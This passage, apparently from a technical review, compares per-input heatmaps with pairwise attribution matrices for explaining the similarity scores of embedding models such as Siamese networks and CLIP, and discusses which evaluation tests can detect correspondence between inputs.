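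Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each channel, so the method assigns that value to the position it came from, or splits it evenly among tied positions. In the example, the first position would keep (4, 0) and the second (0, 8).

In one pair of landmark photographs, the two maps highlight the same building, in the background of one picture and the foreground of the other, so it is fairly clear what the network matched. In two photographs of the same man, the maps highlight the nose and mouth, but the reader has to assume that the network matched nose with nose.

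Earlier work drew boxes around the active regions of the ten channels that contributed most to the score. In a max-pooled network, these boxes can show which part of one image matches which part of the other, because each channel's value usually comes from one place in each image. But they leave out most of the score. Stylianou and colleagues tested a face network on 1,000 pairs of images from the same class and found that the top ten channels contributed less than 30% of the score on average. Their own maps cover every channel, but adding up the channels loses the information about which parts match.

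The maps also support searches for part of an image. Summing the values inside a chosen region of the query, such as an archway, gives that region's contribution to each candidate's score, and sorting the candidates by this sum finds landmarks with similar archways. The sum is made up of row totals, so it shows that something in the candidate matches the archway, but not which part.

With average pooling, Grad-CAM applied to the dot product gives the same map up to a constant factor, because the contributions in such networks are normally non-negative, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes nothing. Grad-CAM is still used for matching networks. *A Few-Shot Metric Learning Method with Dual-Channel Attention for Cross-Modal Same-Neuron Identification* (2025) uses it to show which regions a network relies on when judging whether two images show the same neuron.

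### Weighting channels by how closely they agree

In Liao and colleagues' Similar Feature Activation Map, the weight of channel n is

wₙ = (D − dₙ) / ((N − 1)D)

where dₙ = (uₙ − vₙ)² is the squared difference between the two embeddings in that channel, D is the sum of these differences, and N is the number of channels. The method rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results. Both images get the same weights, so the map of x depends on the partner only through one number per channel. The values do not sum to the similarity score.

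For cosine similarity, Liao and colleagues argue that a channel's weight increases with its contribution to the cosine. Their proof treats the rest of the formula as fixed while that contribution changes, but the rest also depends on the channel's two values. The embeddings (6, 3, 2) and (3, 6, 2), both of length 7, are a counterexample:

| Channel | Contribution to the cosine of 0.82 | Squared difference before normalisation | Rescaled weight |
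|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

The first two channels account for 90% of the similarity, but the map shows only the third. The result would rarely be this extreme with hundreds of channels, but two embeddings can still match exactly on a feature that is very weak in both, and such a feature adds little to their similarity.

Despite this, the method located 69% of the birds in Liao and colleagues' test on CUB. RAM and Grad-FAM, which look only at the image being explained, located 60%, about as many as Zhu and colleagues' decomposition did. Since these two methods found most of the birds without using the partner image, success in this test does not show that a map explains the similarity.

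### Maps without a partner

In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that explanations of pairs are useful for image retrieval, but deliberately omit the partner image to find which pixels a network uses to embed a single image. Their method measures the distance between the image's embedding and that of a black image, then takes the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels. To make the heatmap less noisy, it averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. It then takes absolute values, so a bright pixel strongly affects the distance in either direction.

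The black image is, in effect, the partner of every photograph, so each photograph has only one map per network, which makes the maps suitable for comparing networks. Kobs and colleagues compared networks trained with 14 loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimise. Ranking losses compare images with one another, as FaceNet's triplets do, while classification losses pull each image towards a vector that represents its class.

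On product photographs, the maps of two networks trained with different ranking losses had an average correlation of 0.57 to 0.66. The average was only 0.43 to 0.55 when one network was trained with a ranking loss and the other with a classification loss, although earlier tests had found that the networks performed about equally well. On bird photographs, the average was 0.90 whether the two losses were of the same type or different types. The maps can therefore show differences between networks that accuracy does not, but they contain no information about what two photographs have in common.

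### Splitting the score over pairs of positions

Zhu and colleagues split the partner's embedding as well. If the partner has Q positions and b(q) is the vector at position q, the pair (p, q) contributes

a(p)·b(q) / (PQ ‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine. Apart from the division by the two lengths, this is the same pair matrix that Hamilton and colleagues derived from Harsanyi dividends. Fixing p gives a heatmap of the partner for a single position of x, which Zhu and colleagues call a point-specific map. Summing over q gives the overall map of x, which for average pooling is identical to Stylianou and colleagues' map.

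The earlier example shows what the sum loses. Its partner had the embedding (4, 3), which could be the average of many different pairs of vectors. Here are two of them:

| Vectors at the partner's two positions | Overall map of x | Overall map of y | Rows of the pair matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) and (0, 6) | (0.32, 0.64) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.32, 0) and (0.16, 0.48) |
| (4, 3) and (4, 3) | (0.32, 0.64) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.16, 0.16) and (0.32, 0.32) |

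The first position of x matches only the first position of the first partner, but it matches both positions of the second partner equally. The overall maps are the same in both cases.

For a network that ends in average pooling, the pair matrix can be computed from the existing feature maps, without gradients. Many networks add a fully connected layer, which multiplies the vector a(p) at each position p by a separate weight matrix W(p). For these networks, Zhu and colleagues replace a(p) with W(p)a(p), and do the same for the partner image. They handle max pooling and ReLUs with a mask that records which values passed through, and replace other nonlinear layers with a linear approximation.

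### Matches that the overall maps hid

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two photographs of faces. The overall map of the first face is bright at the eyes and mouth, while that of the second is bright only at the eyes. The point-specific map for the second face's mouth is bright at the first face's mouth, so the network matched the two mouths. From the overall maps alone, a reader might conclude that the network compared the first face's mouth with the second face's eyes, or that the second face's mouth played no part.

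The mouth in the second face looks unimportant because its total over the whole first face is low compared with that of the eyes. Its other matches may be weak, or some may be negative and cancel part of the match between the mouths. The published maps don't show which explanation is correct, because Zhu and colleagues display only positive values. One chosen example shows that an overall map can hide a match, but not how often this happens.

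Their test on CVUSA, which pairs street panoramas with aerial photographs of the same places, is more informative. Each panorama was taken from the centre of the area in its aerial photograph, so each direction in the panorama corresponds to an angle in the aerial view. Zhu and colleagues trained a Siamese network to match the two views, randomly rotating the aerial photographs during training so that the network would learn to ignore orientation. They then rotated the aerial photographs in 8,884 test pairs and tried to recover the angle of rotation from the heatmaps.

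Both procedures start with the brightest pixel in the panorama's overall map. One pairs it with the brightest pixel in the aerial photograph's overall map, and the other with the brightest pixel in the aerial photograph's point-specific map for that panorama pixel. Each estimates the rotation as the difference between the two pixels' angles. In a printed example with a true rotation of 30°, the panorama's brightest pixel was at 90.2°. The aerial photograph's brightest pixel was at 302.1° in the overall map and 122.1° in the point-specific map, so the estimates were 211.9° and 31.9°.

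Across all test pairs, more than 16% of the estimates from point-specific maps were within 3.5° of the truth, compared with less than 12% from overall maps. This difference of at least 350 pairs comes entirely from how the second pixel was chosen.

A random guess would be within 3.5° about 2% of the time (7° out of 360°). The overall maps therefore carry a good deal of information about correspondence, probably because many scenes contain one dominant feature, such as a road, that is the brightest region in both views. This helps less when an image contains several objects. When Baniecki and colleagues tested CLIP, first-order methods scored 0.61 to 0.70 with one object but only 0.28 to 0.37 with four, where a random explanation scores 0.25.

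Most estimates from the point-specific maps were also wrong by more than 3.5°. When either procedure failed, its estimate tended to be off by 180°, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the symmetry of roads seen from above. The network itself may have matched the road ahead with the road behind, in which case a correct explanation would show that match. The test measures whether the maps find the true correspondence between the views, which may differ from the one the network used.

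### Red shoes and a purse

Zhu and colleagues also used their decomposition to search for part of an image, much as Stylianou and colleagues had done. The user picks a point in the query image, such as one on a beard or a shoe, and the system ranks the stored images by that point's contribution to the similarity, without having to recompute their embeddings.

Online workers preferred this search to an ordinary one in 57.5% of 360 ratings when the task was to find a similar part of a face, and preferred the ordinary search in 28.0%. For clothing and other details of people in surveillance pictures, the figures were 47.5% and 31.2%.

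In one search for a person's red shoes, a picture with no shoes ranked sixth. The query's overall map had three bright regions and did not explain the result, but the point-specific map for the shoes highlighted a purse in the retrieved picture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network matched the two because both were red and because the person's arm looked like a leg from that angle.

This mistake was unavoidable because the search ranks pictures by a row total. A strong match between a shoe and a purse can add as much to the score as a match between two shoes.

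Baniecki and colleagues found a similar case in CLIP. For one photograph and its caption, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". Separate heatmaps of the caption and the photograph would not show this interaction.

### Unexpected matches in photographs

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to examine pairs of everyday photographs, with a dot product of VGG-16 features as the similarity score. Some matches were what a person would expect. The eyes contributed to the similarity of two different birds, and the front of one aeroplane matched the front of another. But the model also matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another pair, Eberle and colleagues expected the model to match the large animal in each photograph, but the similarity came instead from a small white calf at the right of the first photograph.

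Some of these findings did not require a pair matrix. A heatmap of the first photograph would probably have shown that the calf mattered, since its matches supplied much of the score. A reader might also have inferred the match between the muzzle and the sheep's head from two heatmaps, if no other regions were bright.

In a harder case, two cluttered scenes both contained a cat, but BiLRP showed that the model had not matched the cats and that many other pairs of regions lowered the similarity score. Separate heatmaps for the two images could not have ruled out a match between the cats.

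Eberle and colleagues also compared illustrations from the old astronomy textbooks that were the same except for a rotation. The model gave them a high similarity score. BiLRP showed that most of the similarity came from elements at the centre and the border that the rotation had left in place, so the score was weak evidence that the model recognised rotated content. They then changed the model to compare all rotated and mirrored versions of the two pictures and keep the highest score. The changed model matched some of the rotated lettering but still largely ignored a planet's triangular shadow.

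The same problem appeared in video frames. A high similarity between successive frames of a footballer taking a corner came partly from the player's movement across the picture and partly from the stationary corner flag. For a golfer, it came partly from a small red object in the grass. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have overestimated how well the model recognised moving people.

### How often contributions are negative

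A heatmap is most misleading when positive and negative contributions cancel. Contributions at the level of positions are never negative in networks that average ReLU feature maps directly into the embedding, because a(p) and b(q) contain no negative numbers. The ResNet-50 networks that Stylianou and colleagues explain are an example. Contributions can be negative if the network has a fully connected layer with negative weights, or if the similarity is traced back to the pixels.

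In CLIP, negative contributions are common. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* examines photographs that contain at least two kinds of object, each appearing once and named in the caption. It adds up the pair contributions between each object's name and each object's region:

| Name and region | Original model | After fine-tuning on similar captions |
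|---|---|---|
| Same object | 97.1% positive | – |
| Different objects | 65.6% negative | 70.1% negative |

Suppose the image region showing a dog contributes 0.06 to the similarity score with the word "dog" and −0.02 with the word "ball". The heatmap for the full caption shows only the sum, 0.04. If the caption did not mention the ball, the dog could look more important, even though its match with the word "dog" had not changed.

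The paper interprets the negative values as penalties for mismatches. This is supported by a second experiment, in which one object in a caption was replaced with a plausible but wrong one. The contribution between the word in that position and the original object's region fell in 95.2% of cases with manually written replacements, and in 74.1% with automatically generated captions. But CLIP does not penalise every mismatch. Objects that often appear together, such as those in kitchens or on tennis courts, frequently had positive contributions with each other's names.

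For text, Möller and colleagues computed pair matrices for 1,000 sentence pairs, using their best adjusted sentence encoder. At the eleventh layer, 38% of the contributions between tokens were negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered its similarity to the other sentence in the pair.

These negative contributions were also large enough to matter. Möller and colleagues added up the top 5% of contributions by absolute size, which came to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. If all contributions were positive, the top 5% would always sum to between 0% and 100% of the score, so the standard deviation could not exceed 50 points. The largest contributions must therefore often add up to more than the score or have the opposite sign, with the many smaller ones making up the difference. To bring the standard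 deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

The proportion of negative values also depends on how the matrix is computed. When Möller and colleagues attributed the score to the encoder's output vectors instead of the eleventh layer, 95% of the contributions were positive, and the negative effect of "poorly" disappeared. This is probably because each output vector already combines information from the whole sentence, which hides the conflict between individual words.

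The BiLRP setting γ controls how much extra influence positive weights get. In Eberle and colleagues' photographs, low values of γ produced noisy matrices with many negative entries, while high values produced mostly positive entries that were less specific about which regions matched. Some negative entries are therefore noise from the method. In their digit-matching test, where the correct matches were known, Hessian×Product also produced spurious negative entries. When such errors cancel within a row, the row total can be more accurate than the individual entries, so a heatmap may be more reliable than the pair matrix.

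## The methods and tests these maps were compared with

Researchers have rarely compared per-input heatmaps and pair matrices on the same test. Eberle and colleagues compared BiLRP only with other methods that score pairs, and an early quantitative study of image similarity compared heatmaps only with other heatmaps. Many of the tests delete parts of only one input, so they could not have shown which methods better capture correspondence between the two inputs. Baniecki and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on CLIP, and the first-order methods did much worse than the pair methods when a caption named several objects.

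### Matching digits with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so Eberle and colleagues started from a rule whose explanation is obvious. The rule counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. Its explanation is a 6 × 6 table with a 1 for every pair of matching digits and a 0 elsewhere.

Eberle and colleagues then trained a network to reproduce the rule. Each digit enters as a vector of ten non-negative numbers, and the vectors of different digits are correlated, which makes the task harder. The 60 numbers of a sequence pass through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and produce an embedding of 50 numbers. After 10,000 training steps, the mean squared error of the predicted count was 0.001. Since the network and the rule gave practically the same outputs, they argued that the same explanation should apply to both.

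Every method produced a 60 × 60 pair matrix, which they pooled to 6 × 6. The score is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the true table, averaged over many examples:

| Method | Formula for a pair of features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Saliency" | (xᵢyⱼ)² | 0.31 |
| "Curvature" | (∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ)² | 0.30 |
| Hessian×Product | xᵢyⱼ · ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ | 0.77 |
| BiLRP with γ = 0.09 | Outer products of LRP maps | 0.89 |

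The name "Saliency" is misleading. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues consist of gradients, but this formula uses neither gradients nor anything else from the network, so it would give the same matrix for a network with random weights. If the pooling adds up the entries for each pair of digits, the result is the product of the two digit vectors' squared lengths, which barely varies when the vectors have similar lengths. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that this method "does not know the task". Its score of 0.31 is therefore not evidence against saliency maps.

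They do not report what an uninformative matrix would score, but we can calculate it. Suppose all 36 entries are 1 and the true table has k matches. The cosine similarity between the two is then k/(6√k), or √k/6. With random digits that can match across positions, each cell has a one in ten chance of being a match, so k averages 3.6 and the score is about 0.3. "Saliency" and "Curvature" did no better than this, so the only informative comparison in the table is between Hessian×Product and BiLRP.

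Eberle and colleagues did not test a per-input heatmap, but a similar calculation suggests that two error-free heatmaps, one per sequence, would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 with the truth. Each cell of the pairwise map is estimated by multiplying its row total by its column total. If the sequences share k digits, each occurring once per sequence, this spreads the score evenly over k² cells, of which only k are real matches. The cosine similarity is then 1/√k, which is 1 for one shared digit, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The estimate of 0.7 is for random sequences of six, which share 2.2 different digits on average.

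That score is not far below Hessian×Product's 0.77. Real heatmaps would contain errors and score lower, but the calculation shows that there is little ambiguity about which digit matches which in short sequences. Longer sequences with more shared digits would distinguish heatmaps from pair matrices more clearly.

The assumption that equal outputs imply equal explanations is also doubtful for methods that use gradients. The network receives only the ten digit vectors, so the counting rule does not determine its output between those vectors, which is what the gradient depends on. Some of the negative entries that Hessian×Product produced may describe the network's slopes correctly, even though the counting rule has no negative contributions.

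### Covering one photograph or both

In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) compared four ways to draw a heatmap for one image of a pair. They write that standard methods do not apply to similarity, because an explanation depends on both images, but they adapted these methods by replacing the class score with the similarity score.

Three of the four methods rely only on how the score changes. A sliding window covers one region after another. RISE covers many random sets of regions and averages the scores for each pixel. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, deletes random patches and fits a sparse linear model to the scores. The fourth method, Mask, uses the network's gradients to learn a small mask that has a large effect on the score.

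The tests used two models that compare embeddings by cosine similarity. One predicts whether two pieces of clothing go together, and the other whether two photographs show the same kind of animal. Each model was tested on 20,000 pairs, half of them labelled as similar. The deletion test removes 1% of the pixels at a time from the explained image, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of similarity scores. With a good map the score falls quickly, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

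Plummer and colleagues do not report a random order of pixels for comparison. But with a random order, insertion and deletion pass through the same kinds of half-finished images in opposite directions, so the two areas are equal on average. Subtracting one area from the other therefore gives a rough measure of how much a map improves on chance:

| Method | Partner | Clothing: insertion | Deletion | Difference | Animals: insertion | Deletion | Difference |
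|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Intact | 57.1 | 50.6 | 6.5 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| Sliding window | Also covered | 56.6 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 1.1 |
| RISE | Intact | 61.2 | 46.8 | 14.4 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 2.9 |
| RISE | Also covered | 58.5 | 50.6 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 73.8 | 3.9 |
| Mask | Intact | 56.1 | 51.8 | 4.3 | 72.4 | 75.9 | −3.5 |
| Mask | Also covered | 55.6 | 52.6 | 3.0 | 72.9 | 76.6 | −3.7 |
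| LIME | Intact | 55.6 | 52.7 | 2.9 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 5.2 |

RISE was the best method for clothing by a wide margin. For animals, the sliding window did no better than chance by this measure, and Mask did worse.

Plummer and colleagues conclude that maps are generally better when the method covers parts of the explained image and leaves its partner intact. This holds for all six comparisons on clothing but only two of the six on animals. The test also favours an intact partner because it deletes pixels only from the explained image, so a map made under the same condition predicts the outcome directly. Covering the partner as well measures an effect that isn't part of the test.

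They also leave the partner intact to limit computation. By their count, using N masks for one image and M for the other takes N × M passes through the model. A Siamese network needs far fewer because it processes the two images separately. For a thousand masked versions of each image, it needs 2,000 passes, and the million similarity scores are then dot products. Baniecki and colleagues use this shortcut for models that score images against captions, and it made the computations more than 20 times faster in one such model.

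### The button in both pictures

Plummer and colleagues also warn that covering parts of both images can give conflicting results, which could make it hard to identify the important regions. Suppose two garments count as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Covering the button in one photograph lowers the similarity, but covering it in both leaves the similarity high.

To put numbers on this, let the similarity be 0.9 when the two pictures agree about the button and 0.5 when they differ:

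| | Partner's button visible | Partner's button covered |
|---|---|---|
| Button visible | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Button covered | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Showing one button raises the score by 0.4 if the partner's button is visible and lowers it by 0.4 if the partner's button is hidden. A method that covers the partner's button half the time averages these two effects to zero, so its heatmap shows the first button as irrelevant.

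The four-term difference, which measures the interaction between two inputs, is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.8. The results conflict only if each button must have a single value. A pair matrix can record the large positive interaction because it has an entry for the two buttons together. Covering both images may therefore add noise to a heatmap, but it provides the information needed to fill in that entry.

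### Whether the heatmaps helped people

Plummer and colleagues doubted that even an accurate heatmap is enough to explain a match. If a picture contains only a necklace, a heatmap can do little more than highlight it, but the necklace may match a ring because both are golden. Their method, SANE, therefore adds an attribute such as "golden" to the heatmap.

They asked 59 people to guess which of two pictures a model had judged more similar to a third. Random guessing would be right half the time:

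| Explanation shown | Correct, clothing | Correct, animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Random heatmaps | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| RISE heatmaps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| RISE heatmaps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 52.5% |

For clothing, people guessed less accurately with RISE heatmaps than with no explanation, yet everyone who saw these heatmaps said they helped. Each of the study's seven versions had a different group of about eight people, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. The ratings are still a reason not to judge a heatmap by whether users find it helpful.

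### Pairwise comparison methods for CLIP

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* compares its method numerically with four others that also score pairs of caption tokens and image patches. First-order maps appear in an illustration but not in the results.

Interaction-CAM is Hessian×Product applied to a hidden layer. ITSM multiplies each token's vector by each patch's vector, and the paper tests it on the output layer and a hidden layer. InteractionLIME randomly masks both inputs and fits a model with one weight for each token-patch pair.

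The first test deletes or inserts the most important patches while the caption stays intact, then does the same for caption tokens while the image stays intact. These are the areas under the curves for OpenAI's original CLIP model on MSCOCO, or COCO for short:

| Method | Patch deletion (lower is better) | Patch insertion (higher is better) | Token deletion (lower is better) | Token insertion (higher is better) |
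|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM, output layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

Three of the four comparison methods did worse than a random order in the patch deletion test, and InteractionLIME did barely better. The same three did worse than random on a second model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on COCO. The paper's method clearly finds important patches, but these comparison methods are easy to outperform.

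InteractionLIME did well on captions and came first on the fine-tuned model's captions. It probably did poorly on images because it had too little data. The paper fitted it to 1,000 masked pairs, but a caption of about 10 tokens and an image of about 200 patches require about 2,000 weights. The paper also suggests that the large number of patches may be the cause. It reimplemented the method because the original code was not available, and found it sensitive to its settings.

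An integrated gradients map of the image would have been a stronger baseline for the patch deletion test, and would probably have scored about as well as the paper's method. The test leaves the caption intact, so the effect of deleting a patch depends on the patch's row total, which is its contribution with the whole caption. An integrated gradients map consists of the same row totals, apart from the reference terms, so it would probably have ranked the patches in much the same order.

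### Pointing from a word to its object

The paper's second test selects the caption's words for an object and checks whether their contributions fall inside the box that people drew around that object. It uses only objects that appear once in the image and have a box larger than one patch. This left about 3,500 pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases where the patch with the highest contribution lies inside the box. The energy score is the share of positive contributions inside the box.

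| Method | Accuracy, COCO | Median energy, COCO | Accuracy, Flickr30k | Median energy, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 79.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 51.4% | 33.5% |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1% | 29.8% | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| ITSM, output layer | 21.4% | 18.1% | 23.3% | 19.5% |

This test can detect correspondence because the explanation has to highlight different parts of the image for different words in the same caption. A heatmap for the full caption has only one brightest patch, so if the caption names a dog and a ball whose boxes do not overlap, that patch can be correct for at most one of them.

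An explanation can be correct and still get a low score. The paper applied the same method to a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and accuracy on COCO rose from 63.3% before fine-tuning to 83.2% afterwards. The method had not changed, so the model must have become better at matching words with objects. Before fine-tuning, the average energy score was 0.92 for sheep but 0.07 for snowboards.

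The researchers also sorted the worst cases, those with an energy score below 0.2, by cause. About half were scenes such as baseball fields and bathrooms, where certain objects usually appear together. CLIP may use the rest of a bathroom when it matches the word "sink", and if so, an accurate explanation should extend beyond the box.

### Both kinds of method on the same tests

Baniecki and colleagues directly compared FIxLIP, which fits one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens, with four first-order methods: GAME, which uses the model's attention weights; Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients; and Shapley values and Banzhaf values, which both mask tokens. A Banzhaf value is a token's average contribution over random selections of the other tokens. The researchers also included the pairwise method from the CLIP study above, which they call XCLIP.

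Their pointing test combines four photographs of different objects, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image. The caption names between one and four of them. The score is the proportion of all contributions, by absolute size, that have the expected sign: positive between a word and its own photograph, and negative between a word and the other photographs. Each result is an average over 500 inputs:

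| Method | Type | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | First-order | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | First-order | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | First-order | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | First-order | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | Pairwise | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | Pairwise | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

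When the caption named one object, the best first-order method was nearly as good as XCLIP. A one-word caption has only one column in its pair matrix, so the row totals and the matrix entries are the same. With four objects, every first-order method scored below 0.4 and both pairwise methods scored above 0.85. A larger version of CLIP gave a similar result for four objects, where first-order methods scored 0.26 to 0.42 and pairwise methods scored 0.77 to 0.87.

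Much of the decline comes from how the score is calculated. It needs a value for every pair of word and patch, which a heatmap doesn't have. If one reuses the same non-negative image map for each of n words, each part of the map can be correct for only one word, so the score cannot exceed 1/n. That limit is 0.5 for two objects, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. GAME and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.33 with three objects and 0.28 with four, very close to these limits. Their maps may have been about as good as such maps can be, but even a good one cannot separate the words.

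The score also depends on the model. FIxLIP reached 0.81 to 0.85 on CLIP but 0.89 to 0.90 on SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind and size.

The second test deletes tokens from the image and the caption together. For each number of tokens, it finds the groups that should have the highest and lowest similarity according to the explanation. It then runs the model on both groups and measures the difference. A first-order method takes the tokens with the highest or lowest values, so each group contains the one before it. FIxLIP can exchange tokens as the group grows, for example by dropping a child's face when a man and a pizza make a better combination.

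The digit images from the earlier sections show why this test can detect correspondence. Suppose the encoder counts digits, the two images contain (3, 7) and (7, 3), and each group consists of one digit from each image. The pair matrix identifies the two groups with matching digits, and both have a score of 1. The heatmaps give all four digits the same value, so a choice based on them is equally likely to be a match, with a score of 1, or a mismatch, with a score of 0.

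On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP outperformed the first-order methods in this test. But XCLIP also failed to rank the tokens correctly, despite its high pointing scores. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to XCLIP leaving out single-token effects and interactions between tokens of the same input. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that a pair matrix leaves out part of the score when the reference inputs are not neutral.

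The 1,000 pairs were the ones with the highest similarity according to CLIP, so the result may not carry over to poorly matched pairs.

A third test masks random tokens in both inputs and checks whether the explanation predicts the order of the resulting similarity scores. FIxLIP did better than the other attribution methods, which reached a rank correlation of about 0.5. However, it is fitted to minimise prediction error on this kind of masked input, which gave it an advantage over methods designed for a different purpose.

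### Which tests can detect correspondence

A short formula separates the deletion tests. Take a linear encoder with a zero reference input, and keep only the features in a set S of x and a set T of y. The remaining score is

s(S, T) = Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in T} Rᵢⱼ

If the partner stays intact, T contains all its features and the inner sum is a row total. Pair matrices with the same row totals then predict the same result for every deletion from x, even if their entries differ. If both S and T can vary, keeping a single feature of each input directly measures the matrix entry for that pair. In a deep network, the formula holds only approximately.

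| Test | What it checks | Can it detect correspondence? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts of one input, partner intact | Row or column totals | No |
| Locating an object with an overall heatmap | Whether the map covers the object | No |
| Comparing with known matches | Individual entries | Yes |
| Pointing from a word to its object | Contributions of selected words | Yes, if the model matches words and objects as people do |
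| Deleting parts of both inputs | Sums over groups of pairs | Yes |

Object localisation does not even check the totals, since maps computed without the partner image still located most of the birds in the CUB photographs. A map can also cover the bird perfectly even when the model relied on the branch behind it.

Known matches give the most direct test, but they require a model whose behaviour the researchers already know. Eberle and colleagues met this requirement by training a network on a rule. Zhu and colleagues nearly met it with rotated aerial photographs, where the geometry gives the true correspondence between the views but not necessarily the one the network used. Pointing tests have the same weakness, because the boxes show what people mean by a word, which may not be what the model used.

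Deleting parts of both inputs avoids the problem by measuring the model's own response. But heavily masked images and captions look unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to them in unusual ways. Baniecki and colleagues address this with a setting for how many tokens to keep. Fitting FIxLIP to inputs with 70% of their tokens left made it describe the model better when up to half of the input was missing, while fitting it to inputs with 30% left made it describe the model better on more heavily masked inputs.

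Passing one of these tests is a poor predictor of passing the others. Interaction-CAM located the right object in more than half of the COCO cases, but its ranking of patches for deletion was no better than chance. Its contributions for selected words were evidently more informative than the contributions summed over the whole caption.

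## When a per-input heatmap is enough, and the limits of pairwise explanations

A per-input heatmap correctly shows how much each part of x contributes to its similarity with one particular partner. That is enough to answer many practical questions, and in those cases a pair matrix adds work without changing the answer. A pair matrix becomes necessary when every highlighted region looks reasonable but it is unclear which region of one input the model matched with which region of the other. Pair matrices share some of the limits of heatmaps and have others of their own.

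### Questions that a heatmap answers

CLIP can classify photographs by scoring each one against a short prompt for every class, such as "a photo of a dog". Each prompt is the same for every photograph, so its embedding works like a classifier's fixed weights. The user wants to know which part of the photograph raised the score, and dividing the score among the words "photo", "of" and "dog" would rarely help. The same applies to a search engine that compares one query with thousands of images. Hamilton and colleagues, who developed a second-order method, still describe first-order maps as a simple way to inspect a retrieval system.

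Heatmaps can also explain a ranking. If y scores higher than another candidate y′, its lead is

s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = e(x) · (e(y) − e(y′))

which is again a dot product with a fixed vector. With a linear attribution method, the heatmap for the lead is the heatmap of x with partner y minus the one with partner y′. In the linear example from the earlier sections, x = (1, 3) has the heatmap (14, −3) with y = (3, 1) and a score of 11. With y′ = (1, 1) the heatmap is (4, 3) and the score is 7. The difference, (10, −6), sums to the lead of 4, so y ranks first because of x₁ and in spite of x₂.

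Hamilton and colleagues do something similar for the retrieved image. They compared two pictures of guitar players, and the heatmap highlighted the guitar. When they used the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, as the background, the heatmap highlighted the player instead, because the guitar no longer distinguished the two results.

A heatmap is also enough when the user asks about a single region of the partner. In a network with average pooling, the partner's embedding is the average of the vectors b(q) at its Q positions. The user can replace this average with the region's share, (1/Q) Σ b(q) over the region's positions, and draw an ordinary heatmap of x. This gives the sum of the region's columns in the pair matrix from a single backward pass. The point-specific map that traced a pair of red shoes to a purse was this kind of heatmap, with the shoes in place of the whole query.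 If one region dominates each overall heatmap and no contributions are negative, the two regions must match each other, as the earlier bound of 80% showed.

Some findings from pair matrices are really about totals. Eberle and colleagues compared faces using two layers of VGG-16. At layer 31, the similarity came from a few features, such as the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it came from more of the face. They suspected that the later layer had lost information needed to match faces, and tested this by training a linear classifier on each layer to recognise 605 people. Accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31. A per-input heatmap would probably have prompted the same suspicion, because it also shows how much of the face contributes.

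### Whether finding a spurious match requires pairs

The strongest examples in favour of pair matrices are unexpected matches. Eberle and colleagues found several in sports videos while studying how robust VGG-16 is to movement. They divided the average similarity of frames at most five apart in the same video by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests that the later layer can identify a scene even as people move through it.

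For a diver, BiLRP traced the similarity to parts of the rotating body, as one would hope. But for the footballer and the golfer, part of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag and the small red object. Eberle and colleagues think a person inspecting the frames would probably have overlooked the red object.

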